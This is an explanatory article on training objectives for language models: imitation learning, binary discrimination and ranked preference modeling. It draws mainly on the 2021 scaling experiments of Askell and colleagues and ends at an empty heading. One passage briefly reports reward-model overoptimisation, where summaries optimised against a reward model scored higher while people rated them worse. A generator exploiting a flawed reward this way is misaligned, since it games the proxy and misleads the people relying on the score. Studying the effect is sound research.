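# Binary discrimination versus imitation learning in language models

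## Copying, classifying and ranking: three training objectives

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After pretraining the model on a large general corpus, developers usually train it further on examples of what they want, such as answers to questions, working code or summaries. Imitation learning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses only good responses and raises the probability that the model gives them. Binary discrimination trains the model to tell responses labelled good from responses labelled bad. Ranked preference modeling, which is for cases where quality has many levels, trains the model to give the better of two responses a higher score.

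*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) compared imitation learning, binary discrimination and ranked preference modeling at Anthropic, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. Binary discrimination typically did about as well as imitation, although it also learns from bad responses, which carry information that good ones lack. Ranked preference modeling did much better than imitation, and its lead often widened as the models grew.

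### How a language model scores a response

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the model with weights $\theta$ gives the next token a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

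This is the log-probability of the response. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the response is more probable. To compute it, one feeds the prompt and response through the network as a single sequence and reads off the probability of each token in the response, so no sampling is needed. The response can come from a person, another model or a test set.

Summing token log-probabilities penalises longer responses. A three-token response with token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of −2.30. A six-token response with probability 0.6 at every token has a lower log-probability, −3.06, although its tokens are more probable on average. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order, giving −0.77 for the short response and −0.51 for the long one. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats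 the sum and the average as separate rewards, and *LUMOS* (2026) converts the average back into a probability to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. Askell and colleagues summed log-probabilities in training and averaged them when comparing responses. Averaging significantly improved their results where responses differed in length.

### How to turn the same network into a reward model

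A reward model is a function $r(x, y)$ that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number for the response's quality. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) requires only that higher numbers go with preferable responses for a fixed prompt, so scores for different prompts need not be comparable.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe the standard way to turn a language model into one that scores responses. It replaces the final softmax, which produces a distribution over tokens, with a small layer that outputs a single scalar. The rest of the network stays, usually with its existing weights. Askell and colleagues read the score at the last token, when the network has processed the complete response. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, built a version on a language model with 0.6 billion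 parameters, and its new layer has only 1,024 weights.

A model trained to copy text and a model trained to judge it can have the same architecture, the same pretraining and nearly the same number of parameters. They differ in the final layer and the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes.

### The three losses

For imitation, the loss is the cross-entropy on a good response $y^{\text{good}}$, which is its log-probability with the sign flipped:

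$$L_{\text{copy}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{good}}_t \mid x, y^{\text{good}}_{<t})$$

Imitation learning uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the response and mask out the prompt, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training. Askell and colleagues found that this masking helped significantly. The formula includes no bad responses. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the good response must lower that of other responses, but the data do not specify which ones.

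The natural loss for responses with a good-or-bad label is the logistic one. Let $z$ be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, let $r$ be the reward model's score, and let $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ be the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reading $\sigma(r)$ as the probability that the response is good gives

$$L_{\text{label}} = -z \log \sigma(r) - (1-z)\log(1-\sigma(r))$$

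which comes to $\log(1+e^{-r})$ for a good response and $\log(1+e^{r})$ for a bad one. Each response stands alone, and a score of zero means even odds.

The pairwise loss needs two responses to one prompt, with scores $r_{\text{good}}$ and $r_{\text{bad}}$:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

The pairwise loss is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The model gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If each strength is written as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the item's score, this probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, so the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the judge's reported preference. Lambert calls the model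 a useful approximation rather than a law of nature, which seems fair. For example, it can't represent a judge who, more often than not, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The three objectives don't quite match the three losses one to one. "Binary discrimination" describes the data, and binary data can be used with either the classification loss, which labels each response separately, or the ranking loss, which pairs a correct response with an incorrect one. Askell and colleagues wrote that for correctness it would be better to predict whether each example is correct or incorrect, but they trained their binary discriminators on pairs so that they could use one architecture for both binary and ranked data. Their finding about binary discrimination is therefore only indirect evidence about the classification loss.

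The vocabulary of the field doesn't help. Lambert complains that some papers say "outcome reward model" for a Bradley-Terry model trained on correct and incorrect pairs. In the original usage the term means a classifier that needs only one labelled response at a time, and that outputs a probability of correctness at every token. (A verifier, in the usage adopted here, is any reward model trained on correct-or-incorrect labels.)

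### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores a good response 1.2 and a bad response to the same prompt 0.2, and we then subtract 0.7 from both scores.

| Scores (good, bad) | Pairwise loss | Single-label loss, good response | Single-label loss, bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.2 | 0.313 | 0.263 | 0.798 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.313 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The pairwise loss is the same in both rows because the difference between the scores is 1 in each, but the single-label losses change. In the first row, the bad response has a positive score, which gives it a 55% probability of being good and a loss of 0.798. In the second row, that probability falls to 38%, and the good response's probability of being good falls from 77% to 62%. The sum of the two single-label losses falls from 1.061 to 0.948, so the second row is better under the single-label objective but not under the pairwise one.

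The slopes of the losses show the same pattern. In the first row, the pairwise loss pushes the good score up and the bad score down with equal force, 0.269 each, so to first order their average does not change. The single-label loss pushes the good score up with a force of 0.231 and the bad score down with a larger force of 0.550, because the bad score is on the wrong side of zero.

The absolute level of a score matters for setting a threshold or comparing prompts, but not for ranking responses to a single prompt, because adding a constant to all their scores leaves the order unchanged. Jacobson and colleagues note that raw Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts, whereas scores for correctness are. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, argue that a reward model trained on pairs can rank ten unacceptable responses but cannot flag that all ten are unacceptable.

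Their remedy connects the two losses. They let annotators reject every response on offer, and treat rejection as one more option with its score fixed at zero. A positive score then means "better than nothing". When there is only one response, the annotator accepts it with probability $e^{r}/(1+e^{r}) = \sigma(r)$, and the loss is the single-label loss above. A good-or-bad label can therefore also be seen as a comparison between the response and a fixed standard. In their experiments, a system that withheld its answer unless the score cleared a calibrated threshold let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses than one that always returned its top candidate.

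### Picking a response and writing one

People put scores to two quite different uses, and claims about one often get repeated as claims about the other.

One use is to choose among responses that already exist. In best-of-n selection, a generator (the model that writes the responses) produces $n$ responses to a prompt independently, a scoring rule rates each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. As Lambert stresses, this does not modify the generator. Selection can succeed only if at least one sample is correct, so it always fails when the generator's pass rate on a problem, meaning the share of its sampled responses that are correct, is zero. At a pass rate of 10%, ten samples contain at least one correct response with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, so even a perfect scoring rule would succeed only about 65% of the time.

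The other use is to train the generator. *GRAM* (2025) lists this as a separate application of reward models, in which reinforcement learning uses the score as feedback to adjust the generator's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Rejection sampling is a simpler method, halfway between selection and reinforcement learning. Developers generate many responses, keep those with the highest scores and fine-tune the generator on them with the ordinary imitation loss. The selection step is the same as in best-of-n, but fine-tuning on the selected responses changes the generator's weights, so the next sample comes from a different distribution.

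A reward model cannot generate text because it no longer has the layer that produces tokens. Imitation learning trains a model to generate text directly, since the loss acts on the probabilities from which the model samples. Comparing the two models' outputs as text would therefore require a further training stage for the reward model, and any difference might come from the choices made in that stage.

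Askell and colleagues avoided the problem by using both kinds of model to score responses. An imitation-trained model can do this because it assigns a log-probability to any response given a prompt, which can be used as a score, like a reward. For code, they drew 100 samples per function from a pretrained model, ranked them by average log-probability under the imitation-trained model and separately by the reward model's score, and checked how often each ranking's top sample was correct. The near-tie between imitation learning and binary discrimination is therefore a result about ranking samples. Askell and colleagues also expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the reward model's quality, but the comparison did not test how well the models generate.

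Sood and Savelka recently made the same kind of comparison and found that the two methods do not always perform equally well. They fine-tuned small open-weight Qwen3 models from Alibaba on multiple-choice tasks. They trained one version only on the correct answers, then ranked all the candidates by length-normalised log-probability. They gave another version a scalar output and trained it on correct and incorrect candidates together, with a loss that reduces to the pairwise one when there are two candidates. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a scene, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 66.75% with the first method and 90.81% with the second. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 95.80% with the first and 96.00% with the second.

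In the same experiments, Sood and Savelka's model reached 90.81% accuracy on HellaSwag with its scalar output. When they ranked the candidates by the same model's token probabilities instead, accuracy fell to 59.15%. Learning to judge text had not carried over to the probabilities the model uses to generate it.

The imitation-trained judge differs from the reward model in two ways: it never trained on bad responses, and its score must be a sum of token log-probabilities, whereas the reward model can output any number. Swamy and colleagues isolated the second difference. On a summarization task, they trained both kinds of scorer with the pairwise loss, on the same preference pairs and from the same starting checkpoint. The scalar output still gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs and picked better summaries in best-of-n selection. When a reward model outperforms an imitation-trained judge,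 part of the gap may therefore come from the form of its score rather than from training on bad responses. A tie is harder to attribute to the form of the score, since the reward model had both advantages and still did no better.

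## The 2021 scaling experiment that compared them

The finding that binary discrimination performs about as well as imitation learning comes from experiments by Askell and colleagues on seven sizes of language model and nine datasets. The models had 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. All had the same design and were pretrained on the same 400 billion tokens, mostly web pages and books, with about 10% Python code. For the coding task, the researchers first trained the models on another 100 billion tokens of Python. They then fine-tuned the models on each dataset in two ways, by imitation and as a reward model, and compared the results on held-out examples. Testing seven sizes also let them see whether the better method's lead grew with scale.

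### Six binary datasets and three ranked ones

The binary group had six datasets, in which a response is either right or wrong. The Anthropic team built one, Code Correctness, from Python functions that come with tests. Another came from *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016), where the task is to supply the last word of passages of about 75 tokens from novels. The other four are parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. In Commonsense Morality, the model judges whether a narrator did something clearly wrong. In Justice, it judges whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable. In Deontology, it does the same for excuses and supposed duties, and in Virtue, it judges whether a character trait fits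 a scenario.

The ranked group has three datasets. Utilitarianism, the fifth part of ETHICS, contains about 23,000 pairs of scenarios that people ranked by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. Hendrycks and colleagues used pairs because well-being is a matter of degree, and they trained their own models on the pairs with the pairwise loss. In HellaSwag, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) gave the opening of a video caption or how-to article and four possible endings, one of them real. Learn to Summarize consists of human choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected these choices at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

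| Dataset | Group | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Correctness | Binary | A function that passes its tests | A function that fails them |
| LAMBADA | Binary | The passage's last word | A wrong answer sampled from a model |
| Commonsense, Justice, Deontology, Virtue | Binary | The correct label | The incorrect label |
| Utilitarianism | Ranked | The more pleasant scenario | The less pleasant scenario |
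| HellaSwag | Ranked | The real ending | A machine-written ending |
| Learn to Summarize | Ranked | The summary a person preferred | The other summary |

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the border between the groups is blurry. For instance, code either passes its tests or doesn't, but code quality looks more like a continuum.

### Code Correctness, step by step

The researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept a function only if the repository's tests ran at least half of the function's lines. After splitting the functions into a training set and a test set, they threw away the human-written code and kept each function's definition and docstring, a short description of what the function should do.

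Each code model up to 13 billion parameters then wrote eight new versions of every function, and the team used the tests to sort these into correct and incorrect. The team left the 52-billion-parameter model out of this task because generating the samples would have taken too much computing power. Each training pair had a correct and an incorrect version of the same function, both written by a model. This was a sensible precaution because, if the human original had been the correct example, a reward model could have scored well by learning to recognise human code, whether or not the code worked.

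The reward model trained on pairs of one version that passed the tests and one that failed, while the imitation model trained only on versions that passed. Both methods therefore depended on the tests. A function whose eight versions all passed or all failed could not supply a pair.

For the ranking test, pretrained code models generated 100 versions of each test function at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The team ranked these versions by log-probability and by reward-model score. The model that generated the training samples, the one that generated the test samples and the one that ranked them were always the same size.

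It is unclear which model produced the log-probabilities. Askell and colleagues wrote in the main text that the imitation-trained model did, but the caption of the figure that plots the results says it was the same model that generated the samples. If the caption is right, the reward model tied with a code model that had not been fine-tuned on this task.

### Measuring the accuracy of the top-ranked sample

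The quantity of interest is how often the top-ranked of $k$ samples is correct. Drawing $k$ samples once per problem would give a noisy answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had met the same difficulty with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples passes the tests. They drew a larger pool of $n$ samples, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged over every possible subset of size $k$:

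$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of subsets that contain no correct sample.

Askell and colleagues adapted this to a ranked pool. Number the $N$ samples from the highest score to the lowest, and let $a_i$ be 1 if sample $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. Sample $i$ comes out on top of a subset only if the subset contains it and the other $k-1$ members all rank below it. There are $N-i$ samples below it to choose from, so

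$$\text{acc@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \, \frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The final figure is the mean over all problems.

Suppose a pool has four ranked samples, and only the second and third are correct. For $k=2$ there are six possible subsets. Sample 1 ranks highest in three of them, sample 2 in two and sample 3 in one, so the accuracy is 3/6. A perfect ranking would put both correct samples first and reach 5/6, which equals pass@2.

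| $k$ | Accuracy with the order wrong, right, right, wrong | Accuracy with a perfect order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At $k=1$ the ranking makes no difference, so the accuracy is the pass rate. As $k$ grows, the subset is more likely to include the highest-scoring sample overall. If that sample is wrong, having more candidates makes the result worse.

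Some of the code curves in the experiment were not monotonic, which Askell and colleagues called a robustness failure of preference modeling. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still give its highest scores to a few bad programs, and a large pool is more likely to include those programs. Accuracy on random pairs would not reveal the problem.

### What the comparison found

On code, the reward model did not do much better than imitation learning. The researchers published most of their results as curves, so the findings mostly show the direction and rough size of differences rather than exact percentages.

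The LAMBADA experiment followed the same plan. The team trained the imitation model on the correct answers. For the reward model, they sampled answers from models of several sizes and built up to two pairs per passage, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. At test time, both models ranked 100 sampled answers per passage, and a passage with no correct answer among the samples counted as a failure for both. The two methods performed about equally well, but both scored rather low, which the researchers attributed largely to the odd spacing and punctuation in the original version of the dataset.

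For Learn to Summarize, the researchers shuffled the human comparisons and split them into about 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. The imitation model trained on the preferred summary in each pair. A method's score was the share of test pairs in which it ranked the preferred summary first. The reward model did far better than the imitation model. It also scaled far better on HellaSwag, where the researchers paired each correct ending with one randomly chosen wrong ending.

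On ETHICS, the reward model was significantly better than imitation at Utilitarianism and about equal to it on the other four parts. The scoring makes that equality more convincing, because even a small advantage for either method should have been visible. In Justice, Deontology and Virtue, a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related items correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues put random guessing at 6.3% on Justice and Deontology, the chance of calling four coin flips correctly. If errors on the four items were independent, raising accuracy per item from 90% to 91% would raise the group score from about 66% to 69%.

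Askell and colleagues plotted the accuracy gap against model size for all nine datasets. They described the split between the two groups as clean and consistent, but also suggested further work.

Stiennon and colleagues had already published results that suggest roughly how large the effect is for summaries. They used pairs of summaries sampled from a supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters. That model's log-probability agreed with human labelers on 54.3% of pairs, compared with 69.7% for a reward model of the same size. The labelers agreed with one another on 70.8%. Increasing model size from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters raised the reward model's agreement from 67.5% to 69.7%, but agreement for log-probability barely changed, going from 54.5% to 54.3%.

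The comparison is a little unfair to imitation. The shorter summary had the higher log-probability about three times out of four, as one would expect from a sum over tokens, whereas labelers chose the longer one slightly more often than not. The Anthropic team used averages instead. Their imitation model was also trained to imitate summaries that people had preferred, while the OpenAI model was trained on summaries written by the Reddit posters. The 15-point gap would therefore probably have been smaller with better imitation training.

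### Why the researchers expected this, and why they cared

Their explanation is that imitation needs good examples. With a ranked dataset, one can train on only the very best responses, which leaves little data, or on many responses, which means copying a lot of mediocre ones. A reward model avoids this tradeoff because it can learn from a comparison between two mediocre responses without copying either.

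In more than half of the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward models, both summaries came from a model, and in about two fifths they were two samples from the same model. The winner may therefore be a poor summary that beat a worse one. Labelers also agreed with each other only 72% of the time, so many winners would have lost with a different judge. In binary data, by contrast, a correct program is correct whatever it is paired with, so a model can safely imitate it.

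Askell and colleagues were interested in ranking mainly for what it might predict about reinforcement learning. They reasoned that a model that struggles to recognise good outcomes will also struggle to learn actions that produce them, and that this must hold when the reward model supplies the training signal. A large lead for reward models over imitation would therefore suggest that reinforcement learning could also go well beyond imitation. It had already done so in summarisation. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback, to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

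The same reasoning suggests that reinforcement learning would bring little gain on tasks with right-or-wrong answers. However, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses can differ from its accuracy on responses from a generator trained to maximise its score. As Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries more strongly against an early reward model, human ratings first rose and then fell, until higher reward-model scores went with worse summaries. The non-monotonic code curves show a milder form of this effect, which arose without any training of the generator.

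### Could the pattern arise without any effect of label type?

Only three of the datasets are ranked, but confounding is a bigger problem than chance. If the gaps were unrelated to the grouping and the nine datasets were independent, the three ranked datasets would have the three largest gaps only once in 84 times. Five of the nine come from a single benchmark, so the evidence against chance is weaker than that. The two groups also differ in several ways besides the type of label, and some of these differences could produce the result by themselves.

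HellaSwag is the clearest example. Askell and colleagues classed it as ranked because the desired ending is merely the most sensible of the options (they say three, although the dataset has four). But Zellers and colleagues had crowd workers check the machine-written endings and replaced any that seemed realistic. The majority vote of five people then matched the keyed answer on 95.6% of questions. With one keyed answer and such strong agreement, these questions look binary. Moving HellaSwag to the binary group would give that group a large exception and leave only two ranked datasets.

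Every wrong ending in HellaSwag is machine-written and every right one is human-written, so a model that trains on both can learn to tell the two kinds of text apart. This gives a reward model another possible advantage on HellaSwag, one unrelated to labels. The Anthropic team removed this shortcut from their code data.

Zellers and colleagues knew about the danger. On an earlier dataset, SWAG, the language model BERT scored 86.7% when it saw the opening and 74.8% when it saw only the endings. For HellaSwag, they used a classifier to filter out wrong endings that were easy to spot, which held BERT to 47.3%. However, they tuned this filter against BERT and generated the endings with the first GPT model, both from 2018, so it may have offered little protection against a 52-billion-parameter model in 2021. An imitation model never trains on the machine-written endings, so it can't learn the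 shortcut. Askell and colleagues suspected that prior training at telling human from machine text helped so much on HellaSwag because the dataset contains model-written answers.

Two of the ties between binary discrimination and imitation could come from an unusually strong imitation baseline. The code models had already trained on a great deal of similar Python, and predicting the last word of a passage from a novel is almost exactly what pretraining teaches. The training data that Paperno and colleagues supplied with LAMBADA are the full text of 2,662 other novels. Askell and colleagues also pointed to the strong baseline, and offered it as a reason why OpenAI researchers had seen a verifier beat imitation on school mathematics with thousands of times less data.

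Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter code model on correct functions, a form of imitation learning. A single sample from it solved 37.7% of their 164 programming problems. Picking the one of 100 samples with the highest average log-probability raised this to 44.5%, and picking a correct sample whenever there was one would have given 77.5%. Log-probability thus captured only about a sixth of the possible gain. If the Anthropic models were at all similar, a classifier had plenty of room to beat even a strong imitation baseline on code, but didn't. This makes the code result the Anthropic paper's best evidence that bad examples added little, at least with that much relevant pretraining.

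The remaining four binary ties, all from ETHICS, are much weaker evidence. Each response is only a label such as "true" or "false", so an imitation model that learns to give the correct label is already doing classification. A large difference between the two methods would have been surprising.

In five of the six binary datasets the response is a word or a label, while in all three ranked datasets it is a passage of text. Log-probability is a good score for a single word, but over a whole passage it also reflects phrasing, common words and how usual the events are, most of which has little to do with quality. A description of an unpleasant morning, for example, may be just as probable as a description of a pleasant one. A reward model can ignore these factors, so one would expect reward models to gain most on passages, whichever kind of label they learn from. Sood and Savelka found a large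 gap on HellaSwag and a near-tie on SciQ, which fits this explanation because both datasets have one correct answer per question, although the models differed in size.

Code Correctness is the only binary dataset with long responses, so it is the only one where short answers can't explain a tie. But it is also the dataset where the imitation baseline had the most help. A fairly simple test would have been to rewrite Utilitarianism as a question about which of two scenarios is more pleasant, with the answer as a label. If imitation had then caught up, the format would explain the gap, since the human judgements behind the labels would be the same.

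The main drawback of using the pairwise loss on the binary datasets was probably that it left less data to train on, since the loss does train the score differences on which every ranking here depends. A classification loss could have used every program the models wrote, including those for functions where all eight versions passed or all eight failed. Losing that data may have held the code classifier back and helped produce the tie on code, but it can't explain the large leads on ranked data.

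These objections apply least to Learn to Summarize, because people actually compared summaries of varying quality and no single summary was the right answer. Even so, the result shows only that a reward model beats a model trained to imitate the winning summary in each pair, and some of those winners were poor. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to compare their method with imitation of an equally expensive set of high-quality human summaries, but could not afford to collect one. Askell and colleagues did not have this baseline either.

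The comparison also didn't include the same summaries with good-or-bad labels, which would have separated the effect of the label from that of the task. Only the paper's experiments on an extra pretraining stage for reward models changed the labels while keeping the text the same, and the binary version worked better in those experiments.

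## When classifying and copying learn the same thing

Four of the six binary datasets in the 2021 experiment come from ETHICS, and imitation and binary discrimination tied on all four. A short calculation shows that they tied because they minimize almost the same function on these tasks. For longer responses, the two methods can learn different things, and how different depends on what the bad responses look like.

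### Two possible answers

In the Justice, Deontology, Virtue and Commonsense Morality tasks, the response is only a label, such as "True" or "False", which Askell and colleagues appended to the text being judged. They trained the reward model on both the correct and the incorrect label, and the imitation model on only the correct one.

Suppose each label is a single token. Before the softmax, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Write $z_{\text{right}}$ and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ for the logits of the two labels. If the model puts nearly all its probability on these two tokens, the imitation loss is

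$$-\log \frac{e^{z_{\text{right}}}}{e^{z_{\text{right}}}+e^{z_{\text{wrong}}}} = \log\left(1+e^{\,z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

This is the pairwise loss with logits in place of reward scores, so a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.313 in either case.

The approximation error is small. If the model gives all other tokens a combined probability of $\varepsilon$, the exact imitation loss is larger by $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, or about 0.01 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Fine-tuning should quickly teach a model that the answer is always one of two words, after which the extra term hardly matters.

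The bad response also adds no information here, because if the correct label is "True", then "False" must be incorrect. Discrimination therefore loses its usual advantage of learning from failures.

The two models still differ in how they compute their scores. The imitation model computes both logits from the text alone, using output weights it already has from pretraining. The reward model reads the text once with each label attached, and its scoring layer is new. Having a new layer could matter with very little data, but the four training sets Hendrycks and colleagues built each have about 14,000 to 28,000 examples, which is probably enough to train it.

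This equivalence is an inference from the format Askell and colleagues published, and they do not state it themselves. It assumes one-token labels, but the same argument applies to longer labels at the token where they differ, provided the model gives the other tokens a probability near 1. If the equivalence holds, ties on four of the six binary datasets are unsurprising, and the finding depends on Code Correctness and LAMBADA.

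The same identity holds for responses of any length if only two are possible. In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) define a model that gives each response a probability proportional to a reference probability times $e^{r}$. They then train it to imitate the preferred response in each pair. If the reference distribution gives each response in the pair a probability of one half, the imitation loss is exactly the pairwise loss. The difference between ordinary copying and pairwise ranking is therefore that a language model's imitation loss compares a good response with every text the model could write, rather than with one bad response.

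### Many possible answers

For a given prompt, let $p_{\text{good}}(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ among good responses and $p_{\text{bad}}(y)$ its probability among bad ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the training responses is good, Bayes' rule gives the chance that $y$ is good:

$$P(\text{good} \mid y) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{good}}(y)}{\alpha\, p_{\text{good}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{bad}}(y)}$$

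The single-label logistic loss is lowest when $\sigma(r)$ equals this probability. Solving for $r$ gives the ideal classifier's log-odds:

$$r^*(y) = \log p_{\text{good}}(y) - \log p_{\text{bad}}(y) + \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The first two terms are the logarithm of the density ratio, which is how much more probable the response is among good examples than among bad ones. The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

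The pairwise loss, which Askell and colleagues used, leads to the same ranking. If we draw one good and one bad response independently and label them $a$ and $b$ at random, the probability that $a$ is the good one is $\sigma$ of the difference between their log density ratios. The ideal pairwise score is therefore the log density ratio plus any constant.

The imitation loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal $p_{\text{good}}$. A perfect imitator therefore ranks responses by $\log p_{\text{good}}$, regardless of $p_{\text{bad}}$.

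Take three candidate responses and two possible sets of bad examples:

| Response | $p_{\text{good}}$ | Ratio if $p_{\text{bad}}$ is uniform | Uneven $p_{\text{bad}}$ | Ratio if $p_{\text{bad}}$ is uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When the bad examples are uniform, the classifier divides every $p_{\text{good}}$ by the same number, so both methods rank the responses A, B, C. When the bad examples are uneven, the imitator still ranks A first, but the classifier ranks B first. If half the training responses are good, B is good 75% of the time and A only 55%.

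A is both the most common good response and the most common bad one, as a bland, all-purpose summary might be. B is the response most likely to be good, but a model could not learn that by imitation.

The classifier's ranking also depends on where the bad examples came from. Replacing them with failures from another source changes the ideal score, even if the good examples stay the same.

### When every response is simply right or wrong

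In the table, each response is sometimes labeled good and sometimes bad. This can happen when judges disagree, or when the prompt leaves out something the label depends on. It can't happen when the responses are programs judged by a fixed, reliable set of tests, because the same program always passes or always fails.

If correctness is a fixed property of each response, the distributions of good and bad responses don't overlap. The ideal classifier gives every correct response log-odds of plus infinity and every incorrect one minus infinity. A perfect imitator gives every incorrect response a probability of zero, since none appears among the examples it copies. So both methods rank correct responses above incorrect ones. The imitator also ranks correct responses by how common they are, but this doesn't affect whether its top response is correct, so any difference in accuracy between the two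 methods must come from imperfect learning.

Classifying and copying learn the same thing only if the good examples cover every kind of correct response that appears in testing. An imitator trained on one textbook's solutions would give zero probability to a valid but unfamiliar method, as it would to an incorrect one. Code Correctness roughly met this condition because models of the same size wrote both the training and test programs.

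The good programs in that dataset were the generator's own samples that passed. A model that imitated them perfectly would therefore give failing programs zero probability and give each passing program its original probability divided by the pass rate. To do this, it would have to learn which programs fail, which is all a classifier has to learn.

In practice, training moves an imitator only part of the way to its target, so its starting probabilities still affect how it ranks programs. Suppose a generator has a pass rate of 10%, and it writes one particular wrong program 20% of the time and one particular correct program 1% of the time. Perfect imitation of the generator's correct programs would move these probabilities to 0% and 10%. A partly trained imitator might be at 10% for the wrong program and 5% for the correct one, so it would still rank the wrong program first. A classifier that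 starts by scoring the two programs equally needs only a small change to rank them correctly.

*Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, a model could give either of two answers that differ only in their last token. Imitation makes the right ending more likely, but the wrong ending may stay likely too. Enough training on that one question would fix this, since the probabilities of the two endings can't add up to more than one, but the problem is harder to fix for new questions.

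So for Code Correctness and LAMBADA, the theory predicts a tie between perfect models, not between the models that Askell and colleagues trained. The ties on those two datasets are therefore empirical findings, and they mean that the two methods' errors happened to lower performance by about the same amount.

### Telling human text from model text

The density ratio also explains an odd result in an appendix to the same paper. Askell and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish human-written tokens from those written by a 13-billion-parameter language model. A third of the training sequences were human text, a third were model text, and a third began as human text and continued as model text. The discriminator started as a pretrained language model and was trained to classify each token separately, using the single-label loss.

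The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each test prompt and ranked them by the average predicted probability that their tokens were human-written. This did much worse than ranking by the language model's own average log-probability, even though human text is generally better than model text.

The explanation they give is that the discriminator's output is the wrong quantity to rank by. Let $P$ be the probability of a token in human text and $P_\theta$ its probability under the language model. If human and model tokens are equally common, an ideal discriminator outputs

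$$D = \frac{P}{P+P_\theta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{1-D}\,P_\theta = P$$

The odds $D/(1-D)$ are a density ratio. They correct the language model's probability but can't replace it.

For the three candidates in the table, let $p_{\text{good}}$ now be the human distribution and the uneven $p_{\text{bad}}$ the model's. The discriminator alone ranks B first, with scores of 0.55 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.20 for C. Multiplying the discriminator's odds for each response by the model's probability recovers the human probabilities, which are $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ for A, $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ for B and $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$ for C, so A comes first again. When Askell and colleagues ranked LAMBADA answers by this product, they improved on the language model alone.

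B was the better choice when the labels recorded quality, but here they record who wrote the text, so a high score means only that a model would have been unlikely to write it. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the word the novelist used, and the human probability is the better guide to that.

The formula doesn't fit the training data exactly. Once a sequence had switched to model text, it never switched back, so a discriminator could also use earlier tokens to infer the origin of later ones. Larger discriminators were more accurate overall but did worse just after the switch, perhaps because they relied more on those earlier tokens.

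### Learning a distribution by classification

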